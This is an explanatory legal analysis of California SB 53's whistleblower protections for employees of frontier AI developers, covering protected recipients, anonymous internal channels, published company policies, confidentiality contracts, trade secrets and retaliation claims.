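Neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5 protects an employee who goes to a journalist or posts a warning online. LawAI notes that SB 53 makes no explicit exception even for imminent danger, so Luskin is wrong to say it protects employees who "warn the public". Other laws offer little protection. Federal labor law protects some public statements that employees make together about their own pay and conditions, but a danger to outsiders is not usually a working condition. The court-made public policy doctrine might cover an extreme case.

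Outside evaluators are also missing from SB 53's list of protected recipients. Section 1102.5 does not cover reports to them either, because they are neither government agencies nor supervisors. This matters for the 2026 dispute over OpenAI researchers' contacts with METR. The law leaves each company to decide whether its staff may talk to an evaluator, though evaluations would be difficult without that permission.

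The omission of OES is odd, because companies must send their own incident reports there. Section 1102.5 partly makes up for it because, as LawAI explains, OES is a government agency, so any employee may report a suspected violation to it. But an incident is not itself a violation, so a covered employee who tells OES about a critical safety incident on the fifth day, while the company still has ten days to report it, may have no violation to disclose. The same employee could safely tell the Attorney General if the incident showed a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk.

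Members of Congress are the most uncertain case. LawAI and Luskin both doubt that a member counts as a "federal authority". Luskin contrasts SB 53 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which expressly protects reports to members of Congress and to committees. Members are clearly federal, and the instruction to construe SB 53 liberally favors including them, but "authority" more naturally suggests an agency that can investigate or enforce.

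Section 1102.5 protects employees more clearly at formal hearings, because it covers testimony before "any public body conducting an investigation, hearing, or inquiry". San Francisco Public Press' *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) describes how a US Senate committee heard from four former employees of Meta, Google and OpenAI in September 2024. A current employee who testified to such a committee about a suspected violation of law would have a good claim to protection. If the testimony were about a danger that breaks no law, protection would depend on whether the committee counts as a "federal authority", and a committee of the California legislature could not.

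| Recipient | Lawful catastrophic danger, reported by a covered employee | Suspected violation of law, reported by any employee |
|---|---|---|
| California Attorney General | Protected | Protected |
| Federal agency | Protected | Protected |
| The employee's manager | Protected | Protected |
| Colleague who can investigate | Protected if the colleague is also a covered employee | Protected |
| OES | Not protected | Protected |
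| Member of Congress | Unclear | Protected in a formal inquiry, otherwise unclear |
| Outside evaluator | Not protected | Not protected |
| Journalist or the public | Not protected | Not protected |

### What the state does with a report

The public cannot obtain a covered employee's report through a public records request. According to AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), the legislature exempted these reports because they may contain information that could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. The exemption applies only to reports under the whistleblower chapter. If a sales employee reports a false safety claim under section 1102.5, the state would need another exemption to withhold the report, such as the general one for complaints to the Attorney General's office.

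The Attorney General may pass a covered employee's report to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or an appropriate state agency. A warning can therefore reach OES or Congress even though the employee might not have been protected when reporting there directly. Before forwarding a report, officials must "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, national security or the developer's cybersecurity. The act does not require them to consider the employee's identity, and it should, though they may well remove the name anyway.

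From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must also produce an annual report for the legislature and the governor with anonymized, aggregated information about the employee reports the office has reviewed. The act does protect the employee's confidentiality in this annual report. There are so few frontier developers that describing a danger could identify the company and then the team, so the office may have to publish little more than the number of reports.

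Even a number would be useful, and past experience suggests that a legal duty to supply it is worth having. *What, If Anything, Is The Attorney General's Office Hiding?* (Bishop, 2015) describes a request for the number of calls to the hotline. The Attorney General's office at first refused to release recent figures and did so only after several emails.

SB 53 does not require the Attorney General to investigate an employee's report or tell the employee what happened to it. OES must at least review the incident reports that companies send. A large frontier developer must give monthly updates to an employee who uses its internal channel, so it has a clearer duty to respond than the state does.

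### What the Attorney General can do

If a report reveals that a large frontier developer violated the transparency chapter, the Attorney General can sue for a fine. But LawAI points out that the office has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken the law. SB 53 does not let the Attorney General order a company to delay a release or add safeguards. The office can pass the warning on, ask the company questions, and look for another law that applies.

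Attorney General Rob Bonta took the last of these courses at the end of September 2026, when his office subpoenaed OpenAI over incidents involving its models, including the Hugging Face break-in. His office also said it was monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The same week, he told a business conference that OpenAI and Anthropic were "a top priority for our office", according to Cheng's *California AG Rob Bonta 'Looking Very Closely' at OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

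On 16 November, Bonta sued OpenAI, alleging that the company developed advanced models without necessary safeguards and deceived the public about their safety (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He argues that the resulting danger to infrastructure, institutions and the public makes OpenAI a "public nuisance" under state law. He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI responded that the suit seemed to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified, and that it had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports since the Hugging Face hack.

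The nuisance claim could allow the state to act on dangers that no AI statute specifically forbids. A court may reject this ambitious use of an old doctrine, but if the claim succeeds, a covered employee's warning about such a danger could lead to a court order.

Employees could also supply the evidence such a case needs. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable". His office accuses OpenAI of having "knowingly" developed and tested models without adequate safeguards (California Department of Justice, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). A written warning from an employee before July would be among the best proof of what the company knew.

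Despite all this activity, Bonta does not appear to have made a public appeal for reports from AI employees. New York's attorney general made one in September, directing workers to a secure portal that accepts anonymous complaints, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026), a local news report. A portal is probably better than a telephone line for explaining a complicated test result and attaching the data.

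Officials will also need people who can understand the data. LawAI urges OES and the Attorney General to obtain specialist expertise and work closely together. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to carry out SB 53, likewise concludes that California must get better at evaluating AI systems and decide how to sort the information it receives. Michael Chen, a member of the study's writing group, has since joined OES, so the state has begun to hire people who know the subject.

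### Contracts that silence employees

Section 1102.5 forbids policies that stop employees from reporting but doesn't mention contracts, and an early draft of SB 53 copied its wording. LawAI warned that this wording would probably not cover a non-disclosure agreement written for one person, because such an agreement is not necessarily part of a wider policy. The final act adds the word "contract", which Gantt considers important because a company could otherwise defeat the protections by having employees sign broad agreements.

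The act contains two separate bans on contracts that silence employees. Under section 1107.1(a), a frontier developer may not "make, adopt, enforce, or enter into" a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a report protected by the chapter. The word "enforce" extends this ban to old agreements. If a researcher signed a broad confidentiality agreement in 2023, the company cannot use it today to stop them from telling the Attorney General about a catastrophic danger.

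Section 1107.1(b) covers the much wider range of reports that section 1102.5 protects, such as reports of fraud or pollution. It prohibits only *entering into* a contract that prevents such reports, so a company could argue that contracts from before 2026 that prevent them remain lawful. That argument would be difficult to win, since courts sometimes refuse on public policy grounds to enforce agreements against legitimate whistleblowers, but repeating the word "enforce" in this subsection would have ruled it out.

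Both bans protect only covered employees. Everyone else must rely on the older rule against policies. That rule probably applies to a standard agreement that every new employee must sign, because a company that gives everyone the same contract has adopted a policy.

A contract that takes away an employee's equity for making a protected report would punish that report, and a court would readily call this retaliation. SB 53 therefore does not need to mention equity clawbacks, which OpenAI's exit agreements allowed in 2024, though the Public Press objects to the omission. The newspaper also misreads the provision on lost equity value, which does not limit what a whistleblower can recover.

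A contract is harder to judge when it bans all disclosure of confidential information and makes no exception for reports to the government. The company may never intend to use it against a whistleblower, but the employee does not know that. The act forbids making a contract that prevents protected reports, as well as enforcing one, so the missing exception could itself be a violation. But the company could argue that the clause does not "prevent" a report that the law plainly allows.

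A worried employee may not want to test that argument. Margaret Mitchell, a former leader of Google's ethical AI team, told the Senate committee in 2024 that for a potential whistleblower "it's you and you alone against a company making a ton of money". The notice of rights that SB 53 requires should help if it explains that the right to report overrides the contract.

Companies can still restrict much of what their employees say elsewhere. A non-disclosure agreement can stop a covered employee from giving test results to a newspaper or an unauthorized evaluator. As far as SB 53 is concerned, a non-disparagement clause can also forbid an employee to call the company reckless on a podcast, even if the employee reveals no secrets and has already told the Attorney General the same thing.

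### Trade secrets

A trade secret is information that is valuable because others do not have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep confidential. Test results, training methods and model weights can all qualify. LawAI explains that an employee who wrongfully discloses a trade secret can face a lawsuit or criminal charges, so protection from dismissal is not always enough.

Since 2016, the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act has given people immunity from civil and criminal liability for disclosing trade secrets in confidence to a federal, state or local official or to an attorney, if they do so "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". An employee who believes that a company has broken its frontier AI framework can therefore give the Attorney General test results that support that belief, directly or through a lawyer.

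The immunity does not clearly cover a covered employee who warns of a catastrophic danger without suspecting a violation, because the purpose of the disclosure is to report a danger, not a violation. SB 53 is unusual in protecting such reports. It forbids the company to retaliate, and suing over a protected report would look very much like retaliation. But the act does not expressly grant immunity from trade-secret claims, and a state law cannot change a federal one. Employees can reduce the risk by disclosing only what the report needs and identifying any violation they genuinely suspect.

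Section 1107.1 does not contain the trade-secret exception that weakens section 1102.5. A covered employee who reports a violation of the transparency chapter can rely on either section, but section 1107.1 is the better choice if the evidence includes trade secrets.

### Should the law protect warnings to the public?

The main case for protecting only reports to officials and superiors is that public warnings could spread trade secrets and dangerous information. Publicizing evidence of weak security could also attract thieves. LawAI suggests that a designated government channel could ease these concerns, particularly if it were the only protected channel. It would also assure employees that their information had reached the people best equipped to handle it.

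This argument depends on such a government body existing. LawAI preferred an agency experienced in handling sensitive information about AI securely. California instead chose its Attorney General, whose office enforces a wide range of laws and has no duty to answer the employee. Because the reports are also exempt from public records requests, an employee who warned of a catastrophe might get no reply and have no lawful way to find out whether anyone had read the warning.

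Publicity can help employees when the law does not. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recall in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that media coverage made OpenAI back down over its exit agreements in 2024, when the law offered employees little protection. However, that disclosure was easier to justify than most, because the public needed to know what the contracts contained and they held no information that could help someone build a weapon.

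A narrow exception would meet most of the objections. The law could protect a public warning if the danger was serious and imminent, the employee had already told the Attorney General, and the state had not responded within a fixed time. It could also require the employee to leave out technical details that would help someone cause the harm. Some employees would still misjudge the danger, and companies would worry about that. But the state could usually prevent a public warning by answering the first report promptly.

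## What must a company's anonymous reporting channel provide?

A large frontier developer must give its covered employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting dangers and violations. Section 1107.1(e) of the Labor Code also requires the developer to send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and to share reports with its officers and directors every quarter. The act does not guarantee employees a reply if they report any other way.

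### What the act requires

The channel must accept reports about catastrophic dangers and about violations of the transparency chapter, the same two kinds of report that a covered employee could take to the Attorney General. The employee only has to believe "in good faith" that the information indicates such a danger or violation, whereas protection from retaliation requires reasonable cause.

An employee who fears a smaller accident has no statutory right to use the channel. For example, a tester might think that a model could escape control and injure five people. That would be a critical safety incident if it happened, but five injuries are too few for the risk to count as catastrophic. LawAI argues that a protected internal channel for such warnings could have encouraged companies to prevent incidents as well as report them. It would still be sensible for companies to accept these reports.

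The act requires the internal process to be "reasonable" but does not define the word. LawAI worries about a channel run by the company's own lawyers, who owe their duty to the company, or by an executive who might be the subject of a report. A court would surely reject a process that made employees log in under their own names, but it might well accept one run by the legal department, because the act does not specify who must run it.

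The act also does not expressly require the company to investigate reports. But according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the monthly update must cover "the status of the large frontier developer's investigation" and the actions the company has taken, which suggests that the company must at least read the reports.

### One report, from February to June

Suppose a tester at a large frontier developer finds that a model's filter for blocking advice on making pathogens fails in a third of attempts. The company plans to release the model in the summer. On 10 February, the tester anonymously describes the problem on the company's reporting website.

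The company now has to answer someone it cannot identify. The usual solution is a secure mailbox. The website gives the tester a case number and a password, which the tester uses to log in, read messages and reply. The company sees only the case number. OpenAI's Integrity Line, the hotline it opened in 2024, also allows two-way messages. OpenAI says it can send questions through the line while the person reporting stays anonymous, and that it has no access to metadata that would identify them.

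The company must send the tester a first update by 10 March. It might write that two engineers have started to repeat the test, and ask which version of the filter failed. Saying that the report is "under review" would be enough if nothing else had happened, but the company must describe anything it has done in response.

If the company uses calendar quarters, its officers and directors must receive the report and the response so far by 31 March. The company updates the tester again in April and May. Suppose that the engineers confirm the failure, and that in May the tester also alleges that the chief technology officer has told the team to leave the result out of the transparency report.

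This accuses an officer of wrongdoing, so the company no longer has to share the material with that officer. The company must still give the material to the other officers and the directors by 30 June, in the second quarterly briefing. They will also learn whether the company has fixed the filter or postponed the release, and can compare this with what they heard in March.

The exclusion gives the whistleblower only limited protection. It removes the company's duty to brief the accused officer but does not forbid it from doing so, although a process that passed accusations to the accused would hardly be reasonable. In this example, the chief technology officer also saw the original report in March and may be able to guess who sent the new one.

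A quarterly briefing is slow for an urgent danger. The directors may not see a report filed on 2 January until the end of March, and the company could release the model before then. The employee can report to the Attorney General at the same time, and would be wise to do so if the release is close.

If the monthly updates never arrive, the tester can also report the company to a government agency. Failing to send the updates violates the whistleblower chapter, and section 1102.5 covers reports by any employee with reasonable cause to believe that this has happened. However, the $1 million fines apply only to violations of the transparency chapter, so they do not cover a defective channel.

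### Notice of rights

Section 1107.1(d) requires every frontier developer, even one too small to need a reporting channel, to notify covered employees of their rights. The developer can either post a notice in the workplace or give each covered employee a written notice every year, which the employee must acknowledge. A developer that posts a notice must also "periodically" send an equivalent notice to covered employees who work remotely.

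A poster is easier for the company, which doesn't have to decide who is covered before putting it up. It also reaches colleagues outside the covered group. But nobody has to read it, and the act does not define "periodically", so a remote employee could wait a long time for a reminder. A written notice creates a record that the employee received it, but it requires the company to keep a list of covered employees, which it may later have to defend.

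The act does not prescribe the wording of either notice. A useful notice would give the Attorney General's hotline number and, at a large developer, describe how the internal channel works.

### Can the company work out who reported?

LawAI expects that companies will often be able to identify people who use the channel, even when their reports are unsigned, especially if only covered employees may use it. Suppose 300 employees may use the channel, but only eight ran the test described in a report. If three of those eight objected to the result at a meeting, the company has three likely authors.

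Opening the channel to the whole staff would help hide a report's author only if other people could have known the same facts. The author can leave out revealing details, but this makes the problem harder to check, and OpenAI warns that it may be unable to investigate a misconduct report that is too vague. The quarterly briefings also increase the number of people who might recognize the author. The act requires companies to share the "disclosures" and does not specify whether they may remove identifying details first, though a careful company would remove them.

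LawAI also points out that the act does not expressly bar a company from trying to find out who wrote a report. But the act requires a process through which an employee "may anonymously disclose" information, and a company that traces the people who use that process is not offering anonymity. A court must construe the act liberally and could easily find that deliberate tracing breaches this duty.

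Stopping people from guessing who wrote a report would be much harder. A manager may recognize a phrase from an earlier email, and a security team that monitors computers to prevent leaks may already know who opened the test results that evening. The company could identify the employee without trying to.

Luskin also objects that the act requires anonymity inside the company but does not explicitly guarantee confidentiality. A confidential source, unlike an anonymous one, gives their name to an investigator who keeps it secret. Investigators can often do more with a witness they can interview, so some employees will want to give their names. The act does not expressly require the company to keep those names from the employees' managers.

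### When a report loses its protection

Because the two standards of belief differ, an employee may be entitled to use the channel but lack protection against retaliation if their anonymity fails. For example, a covered employee might read part of an activity log and sincerely report that a model has escaped onto the internet, even though the log is clearly labeled at the top as a record of a simulation. The report meets the good-faith test for using the channel, but it probably fails the reasonable-cause test because a reasonable person in the same job would have read the heading.

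If the company identifies and demotes the employee who wrote the report, section 1107.1(a) may not protect the employee, even though they used the channel as intended. LawAI calls this mismatch a flaw in the act. Section 1102.5 does not fix it, because it also requires reasonable cause.

One argument for having two standards is that a mistaken internal report does little damage, so it makes sense to accept warnings on thin evidence, while a lawsuit is expensive, so the law can reasonably require more before allowing one. Few specialists will make a mistake as bad as the one in the example. The employee would also have a fairly strong claim under the court-made doctrine that punishing someone for using a channel created by statute violates public policy.

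The gap between the two standards is still unjustified, because the legislature wanted employees to come forward before they were sure, and those with the least evidence most need reassurance. The legislature could have protected anyone who uses the channel in good faith and kept the stricter standard for reports made outside the company.

Whether employees who use the channel are protected from retaliation may also depend on who receives the report. LawAI writes that the act clearly prohibits retaliation against employees entitled to use the channel, but section 1107.1(e) contains no such prohibition. Employees have to rely on section 1107.1(a), which covers reports to a short list of recipients that may not include a compliance officer.

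A court would probably still find that employees who use the channel are protected. The company must share the report with its officers within the quarter, and they do have authority over the employee. A compliance officer who handles warnings about catastrophic risks might also count as a covered employee. Otherwise, the legislature would have required companies to build a channel but left the people who use it unprotected.

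Section 1102.5 also protects every employee who uses the channel to report a suspected violation of law, provided that the company gives them access to it. As LawAI explains, the section protects reports to people with the authority to investigate violations, and a channel for reporting violations necessarily leads to such people.

### What companies have published

Employees can judge a channel more easily if they and outside experts can read its rules. In July 2025, AIWI began a campaign, with more than 35 signatories, to persuade AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. One unnamed company responded with a cease-and-desist letter, The Information reported.

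OpenAI published its policy in 2024. In the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025), a November survey of AI companies, Anthropic and xAI said they had policies but had not made them public. Anthropic published part of its policy the next month. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) noted that Anthropic was the first company to do so without pressure from a scandal or a regulator, although SB 53 was about to take effect.

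The table compares five companies, using their own documents and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card with evidence up to 3 June 2026. The institute gave a zero wherever it had no information, so "none credited" may mean that a company has a feature but has not disclosed it.

| Company | Published rules | Who receives reports | Anonymous reporting | Outside operator | Route to the board |
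|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Full policy, revised January 2026 | Managers, Compliance, HR, Legal, Security or the Integrity Line | Yes, with messages in both directions | Yes, though OpenAI's Compliance team manages the line | Staff may pass reports to the audit committee or the safety committee |
| Anthropic | Policy on breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy only | Responsible Scaling Officer, or the president if that officer is accused (December 2025 version) | Yes, with messages in both directions | Yes, NAVEX | No separate route credited for reports about executives |
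| Google DeepMind | No separate policy; Google's code of conduct describes channels | Several channels named in the code | No two-way anonymous system credited | None credited | Separate route credited for reports about executives |
| Meta | Summary in its code of conduct; AI protocol under development | Under the planned protocol: a governance team, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk | Planned; no two-way system credited | Yes | No separate route credited for reports about executives |
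| xAI | None | Not public | No two-way system credited | None credited | No separate route credited for reports about executives |

Anthropic's published whistleblowing policy covers breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing severe risks. But the company has designated a different document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, as its legally binding framework under SB 53. An employee who thinks Anthropic has broken that framework may therefore need the company's broader whistleblowing policy. Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute that this broader policy covers violations of law, but has not published it. In February 2026 Anthropic also gave employees a way to make informal inquiries about possible breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which should help people who aren't sure they have anything to report.

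Meta says that all reports under its new protocol will ultimately go to the Chief AI Officer, among others. If SB 53 covers Meta, the company will need an exception for reports that accuse the Chief AI Officer. Meta was still developing the protocol about five months after the act took effect, though its existing hotline may already meet some of the requirements.

xAI has disclosed the least. It has stated that its employees have protections for telling government agencies about "imminent threats to public safety", which is narrower than SB 53, since the act does not require a danger to be imminent.

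### OpenAI's policy and the act

OpenAI's policy is the most detailed of these and the easiest to compare with the law. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found that the January revision, which expanded the policy from three pages to 13, at least partly addressed eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations, including three of the five it considered critical. AIWI had sent its criticisms to OpenAI's leadership, but the company said it was already rewriting the policy.

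The revision gives the Compliance team the central role in handling reports, which reduces AIWI's earlier concern about the legal department's influence. It also goes further than SB 53 in covering contractors and in protecting reports to Congress, which the act may not protect.

AIWI found no explicit commitment in the policy to four things:

- monthly updates during an investigation
- quarterly reports to officers and directors
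- annual notice of employees' rights
- a separate procedure for accusations against senior leaders

These omissions do not prove a violation, because the act requires OpenAI to do most of these things but not to describe them in this policy. OpenAI could also display a poster instead of sending the annual notice. Still, an employee deciding whether to trust the channel would want to know that they will receive monthly updates.

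OpenAI's policy is weakest on the reports most central to SB 53. It separates "misconduct", such as a broken law, from "AI safety concerns", such as inadequate safeguards. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and normally to provide an update within 30 days. For a safety concern, it promises only to follow up and to tell the employee when the review has ended. SB 53 entitles a covered employee who reports a catastrophic danger to monthly updates, even if the danger breaks no law, but the policy does not say so.

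OpenAI also says that its review of a safety concern is not a formal investigation. The reviewers ask whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, and may conclude that it is a business matter already in the proper hands. This is reasonable for ordinary technical disagreements about safety, which researchers have constantly. It is less suitable when an employee complains that the proper decision-makers are about to do something dangerous. In that case, the Compliance team can take the matter to the board's Safety and Security Committee, but AIWI found no procedure for the employee to go there directly.

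OpenAI's policy defines good faith as "a reasonable belief" that misconduct may have occurred or that a safety concern needs more attention. This sounds closer to the act's stricter test than to a test of honest belief. But the policy treats a report as bad faith only if the employee knows it is false or misleading, so it is unclear whether the policy protects an employee who is honest but careless. OpenAI could resolve this by promising to protect every honest report.

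OpenAI's policy does not restrict who may use the anonymous line, but a company can open a hotline to everyone without conceding that everyone has the act's special protections. AIWI welcomed the lack of restriction, but read too much into it by suggesting that OpenAI might regard all its employees as covered. The policy does not prove that a sales employee, for example, is covered.

### How the policies score

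The Future of Life Institute scored nine AI companies' whistleblowing policies from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria, taken mainly from international standards and the European Union's whistleblowing directive. Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google DeepMind 5.6, OpenAI 5.4, Meta 4.7 and xAI 1.0. The differences among the top three are too small to be very meaningful.

At least one of the scores looks like a mistake. The institute gave OpenAI zero for anonymous two-way communication, which the company's policy explicitly offers. Full marks on this point would raise OpenAI's overall score, an average of five category averages, from 5.4 to about 5.6. But the institute also gave OpenAI full marks for response times that the company promises only for misconduct reports. It also credited OpenAI with a separate channel for complaints about senior executives, although AIWI could not find such a procedure in the policy.

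The scores also depend heavily on what companies say about themselves. Google DeepMind came second without publishing a separate policy, largely because of its survey answers. A decent score can also reveal little about how a company treats its critics. Meta received one, yet the institute reports that an arbitration ruling bars Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Meta policy director, from promoting her memoir or disparaging the company, and that she faces fines of $50,000 per breach. SB 53 would not protect a memoir, but a Meta employee might reasonably consider her case before using the company's hotline.

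There is little public evidence about whether employees trust these channels. AIWI says it has evidence that many AI employees don't know, understand or trust their companies' policies. The Future of Life Institute recommends an anonymous staff survey in which at least 70% agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. All nine companies scored zero for measuring how well their systems work, a category that includes retaliation rates and whistleblower satisfaction. Anthropic promised in December 2025 to monitor compliance with its policy, but AIWI had no details of what it would measure.

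### Is it safe to report internally?

Data from other industries gives employees some reason to be cautious about reporting internally. AIWI cites Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) data showing that 75% of successful whistleblowers in 2021 had first reported internally, as had 95% of those in the retaliation cases the SEC documented. If the two groups were comparable, people who reported internally first would have been about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as those who did not (95/75 divided by 5/25).

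The groups are not really comparable, since one includes only people whose cases succeeded. Part of the difference is also unavoidable, because a company can't punish someone for a report it doesn't know about. But the figures help explain why the National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group, advises people to generally avoid internal channels, especially those run by company lawyers.

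SB 53 makes internal reporting safer than it is under some federal laws. As AIWI notes, the Supreme Court held in *Digital Realty* that the Dodd-Frank Act's ban on retaliation does not protect people who report only inside their companies and not to the SEC. A covered employee in California who reports only to a manager can still be protected. Anonymity should also reduce the risk if the report's contents don't identify its author. AIWI recommends seeing an independent lawyer before raising a serious concern. The best time is before writing the report, while the employee can still decide which details to include.

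## What can an employee do after retaliation?

An employee who faces retaliation for a report protected by SB 53 can sue and ask a judge for a temporary order, such as one restoring their job, while the case continues. If the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company has to prove that it would have done the same thing without the report. The whistleblower chapter mentions injunctions and attorney's fees but not money damages, so whether employees can recover damages is disputed.

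Suppose a safety researcher at a large frontier developer in San Francisco emails a manager on 1 March. The researcher warns that the model's filter for blocking advice on making pathogens keeps failing in tests, and that releasing the model in May could lead to mass deaths. On 31 March the company dismisses the researcher, citing two missed deadlines and friction with colleagues. SB 53 protects the email because the researcher's job is to assess catastrophic risks, the researcher had good evidence, and the manager had authority over the researcher.

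### What counts as retaliation

The chapter does not define retaliation, but dismissal is the clearest example. *Retaliation and Discrimination Complaints*, a guide from the California Labor Commissioner's Office, which enforces the state's labor laws, also lists demotion, suspension, cuts in pay or hours, and refusal to hire or promote. *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit Within California's TFAIA*, a guide for lawyers from CEB, adds harassment and reassignment to undesirable roles.

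An AI company can also punish a researcher in subtler ways, such as taking away computing power or access to unreleased models. California courts generally ask whether an action materially affected the terms or conditions of the job. Losing computing power needed for one's research might well meet that test, but a manager's coldness in meetings would not.

The company must also have known about the employee's report. The California Labor Commissioner's Office's *2020 Retaliation Complaint Report* lists four elements of a claim: a protected activity, the employer's knowledge of it, an adverse action, and a causal link. The company's knowledge is easy to prove here because the manager received the email. An employee who used the anonymous channel would have to show that the company had found out, or guessed, who wrote the report.

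Unlike section 1102.5, SB 53 does not expressly protect people whom the employer only suspects of reporting. It refers only to retaliation for "disclosing" information. If a company fired the wrong person over an anonymous warning about a danger that broke no law, that person might have no claim under SB 53. LawAI points out that SB 53 also doesn't cover employees' relatives, although spouses in the Bay Area often both work in AI. Section 1102.5 protects relatives only when the original report concerned a suspected violation of the law.

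### The Labor Commissioner or the courts

The researcher can complain to the Labor Commissioner or go to court, but the Commissioner might not accept the complaint. *Laws that Prohibit Retaliation and Discrimination*, the California Labor Commissioner's Office's June 2026 list of the retaliation laws it enforces, includes section 1102.5 but not SB 53's section 1107.1. However, it also includes section 98.6, which protects employees who exercise "any rights afforded them". The whistleblower chapter refers to administrative proceedings and citations, so the legislature evidently expected the agency to handle some of these cases. A researcher who also suspected a violation of law could avoid this uncertainty by complaining under section 1102.5.

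The researcher would normally have to file the complaint within one year of the dismissal. An investigator, who represents neither side, typically interviews the researcher two or three times and questions the company and witnesses. The investigator can also subpoena evidence. Hearings are rare. If the Commissioner finds retaliation, the company has 30 days to comply with an order that may include reinstatement, lost wages with interest, and the removal of negative reports from the personnel file. If the company refuses, the agency's lawyers sue to enforce the order. If the Commissioner finds too little evidence, the researcher can still go to court.

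Filing a retaliation claim with the state is fairly simple but very slow. CalMatters (2023), a California news outlet, reported that 4,878 retaliation claims were awaiting investigation in April 2023, and that the state had told lawyers it was hearing cases from five years earlier. A McDonald's franchise in Los Angeles fired Lizzet Aguilar and three colleagues in September 2020 after they complained about COVID safety. They won their case in February 2023, but months later Aguilar was still waiting to return to her old job.

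The researcher should also leave details of how the filter failed out of the complaint, because they could become public. According to the agency's 2020 guide, information obtained in an investigation is open to public records requests. SB 53 exempts a covered employee's report from such requests but does not clearly exempt a later retaliation complaint.

SB 53's whistleblower chapter does not require employees to file a complaint with the Labor Commissioner before suing. A lawsuit costs more than a complaint, but it allows the employee's lawyers to demand internal messages and question managers under oath. Pursuing both at once may not work, because section 98.7 of the Labor Code (Justia, *2024 California Code*, 2024) lets the Commissioner close a complaint when the employee sues over similar facts.

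### The two-step proof

In court, section 1107.1(g) divides the burden of proof between the two sides. The researcher must first show that the report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the dismissal (the "preponderance of the evidence" standard). A contributing factor is anything that, alone or with other factors, tends to affect the decision in any way, so the report does not have to be the main reason.

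The company must then show by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the researcher for legitimate, independent reasons even without the report. This means its account must be highly probable, a stricter standard than a preponderance of the evidence but less strict than the proof beyond a reasonable doubt required for a criminal conviction.

Courts do not work with percentages, but rough numbers can illustrate the difference. Suppose a jury thinks there is a 60% chance that the email contributed to the dismissal, and a 60% chance that the company would have fired the researcher anyway. The researcher wins, having met the first standard, because the company's 60% is well short of the "highly probable" that the second standard requires.

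For the first step, the researcher might point to the short gap between the email and the dismissal, a good performance review in February, and a message in which the manager complained about having to discuss the filter again. It would also help if colleagues had missed similar deadlines and kept their jobs. In reply, the company would need stronger evidence than a manager's recollection, such as a written warning from January. A plan to dismiss the researcher dated before 1 March would be very hard to rebut.

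The burden of proof shifts to the company only on the cause of the dismissal. The researcher still has to prove that they were a covered employee and had reasonable cause to believe that the danger was specific, substantial and large enough. A company with a weak explanation for the dismissal may therefore prefer to contest these points.

### *Lawson v. PPG*

Section 1107.1(g) closely copies section 1102.6, the rule for claims under section 1102.5. The California Supreme Court explained the older rule in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc.* (Kruger, 2022).

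Wallen Lawson was responsible for stocking PPG's paint in Lowe's stores in Southern California. By his account, his supervisor told him in spring 2017 to tint slow-selling paint the wrong shade, so that Lowe's would have to sell it at a deep discount and PPG would not have to buy it back. Lawson made two anonymous complaints to the company's ethics hotline and told the supervisor he would not take part. PPG investigated and eventually told the supervisor to stop, but left him in charge of Lawson. Some months later, PPG fired Lawson on the recommendation of the supervisor and the supervisor's boss.

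PPG had a plausible reason for firing Lawson. He had often missed his sales targets, his evaluation scores had dropped sharply, and the company had put him on a performance improvement plan that same spring. A federal trial court applied an older test from discrimination law, which required Lawson to show that PPG's stated reason was a pretext. The court found that he had too little evidence of pretext and rejected his claim without a trial.

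The Supreme Court held unanimously that this was the wrong test. Under the older test, courts look for one true reason for the employer's decision, but an employer can have a genuine complaint about someone's work and also want to punish them for a report. Under section 1102.6, employees do not have to disprove the employer's reason, only show that retaliation also contributed to the decision. The court did not decide whether PPG had retaliated.

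The researcher can therefore still have a case even if they did miss the deadlines. This matters in practice because a company can usually find something true to criticize in an employee's record, particularly if the employee has spent weeks arguing against a release.

Under *Lawson*, the employee still has to prove an intent to retaliate, and a company with overwhelming evidence that it would have made the same decision anyway can ask a judge to end the case before trial. PPG objected that the test would let too many meritless claims through. Justice Kruger answered that if the company wanted a stricter test, it should ask the legislature for one.

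### A dismissal within 90 days

The researcher lost their job 30 days after the email, so a newer rule may apply. Since 2024, the California Legislature's *Protected employee conduct* (2023) has created a presumption in favor of an employee's claim if the employer acts against the employee within 90 days of certain protected activities. The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence.

The presumption in section 98.6 of the Labor Code covers conduct protected by Chapter 5, which includes reports under section 1102.5. SB 53's whistleblower protections are in Chapter 5.1, which section 98.6 does not list. The legislature copied the older rules on burdens of proof and injunctions into SB 53, but not the presumption. The presumption therefore probably does not apply to a report only about a danger that breaks no law.

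The researcher's one decent counterargument is that the right to report a catastrophic danger is among the "rights afforded them" that section 98.6 also protects. A court could accept this. But SB 53's instruction to construe the act liberally does not extend to section 98.6, and reading that phrase so broadly would leave the section's list of chapters with little purpose.

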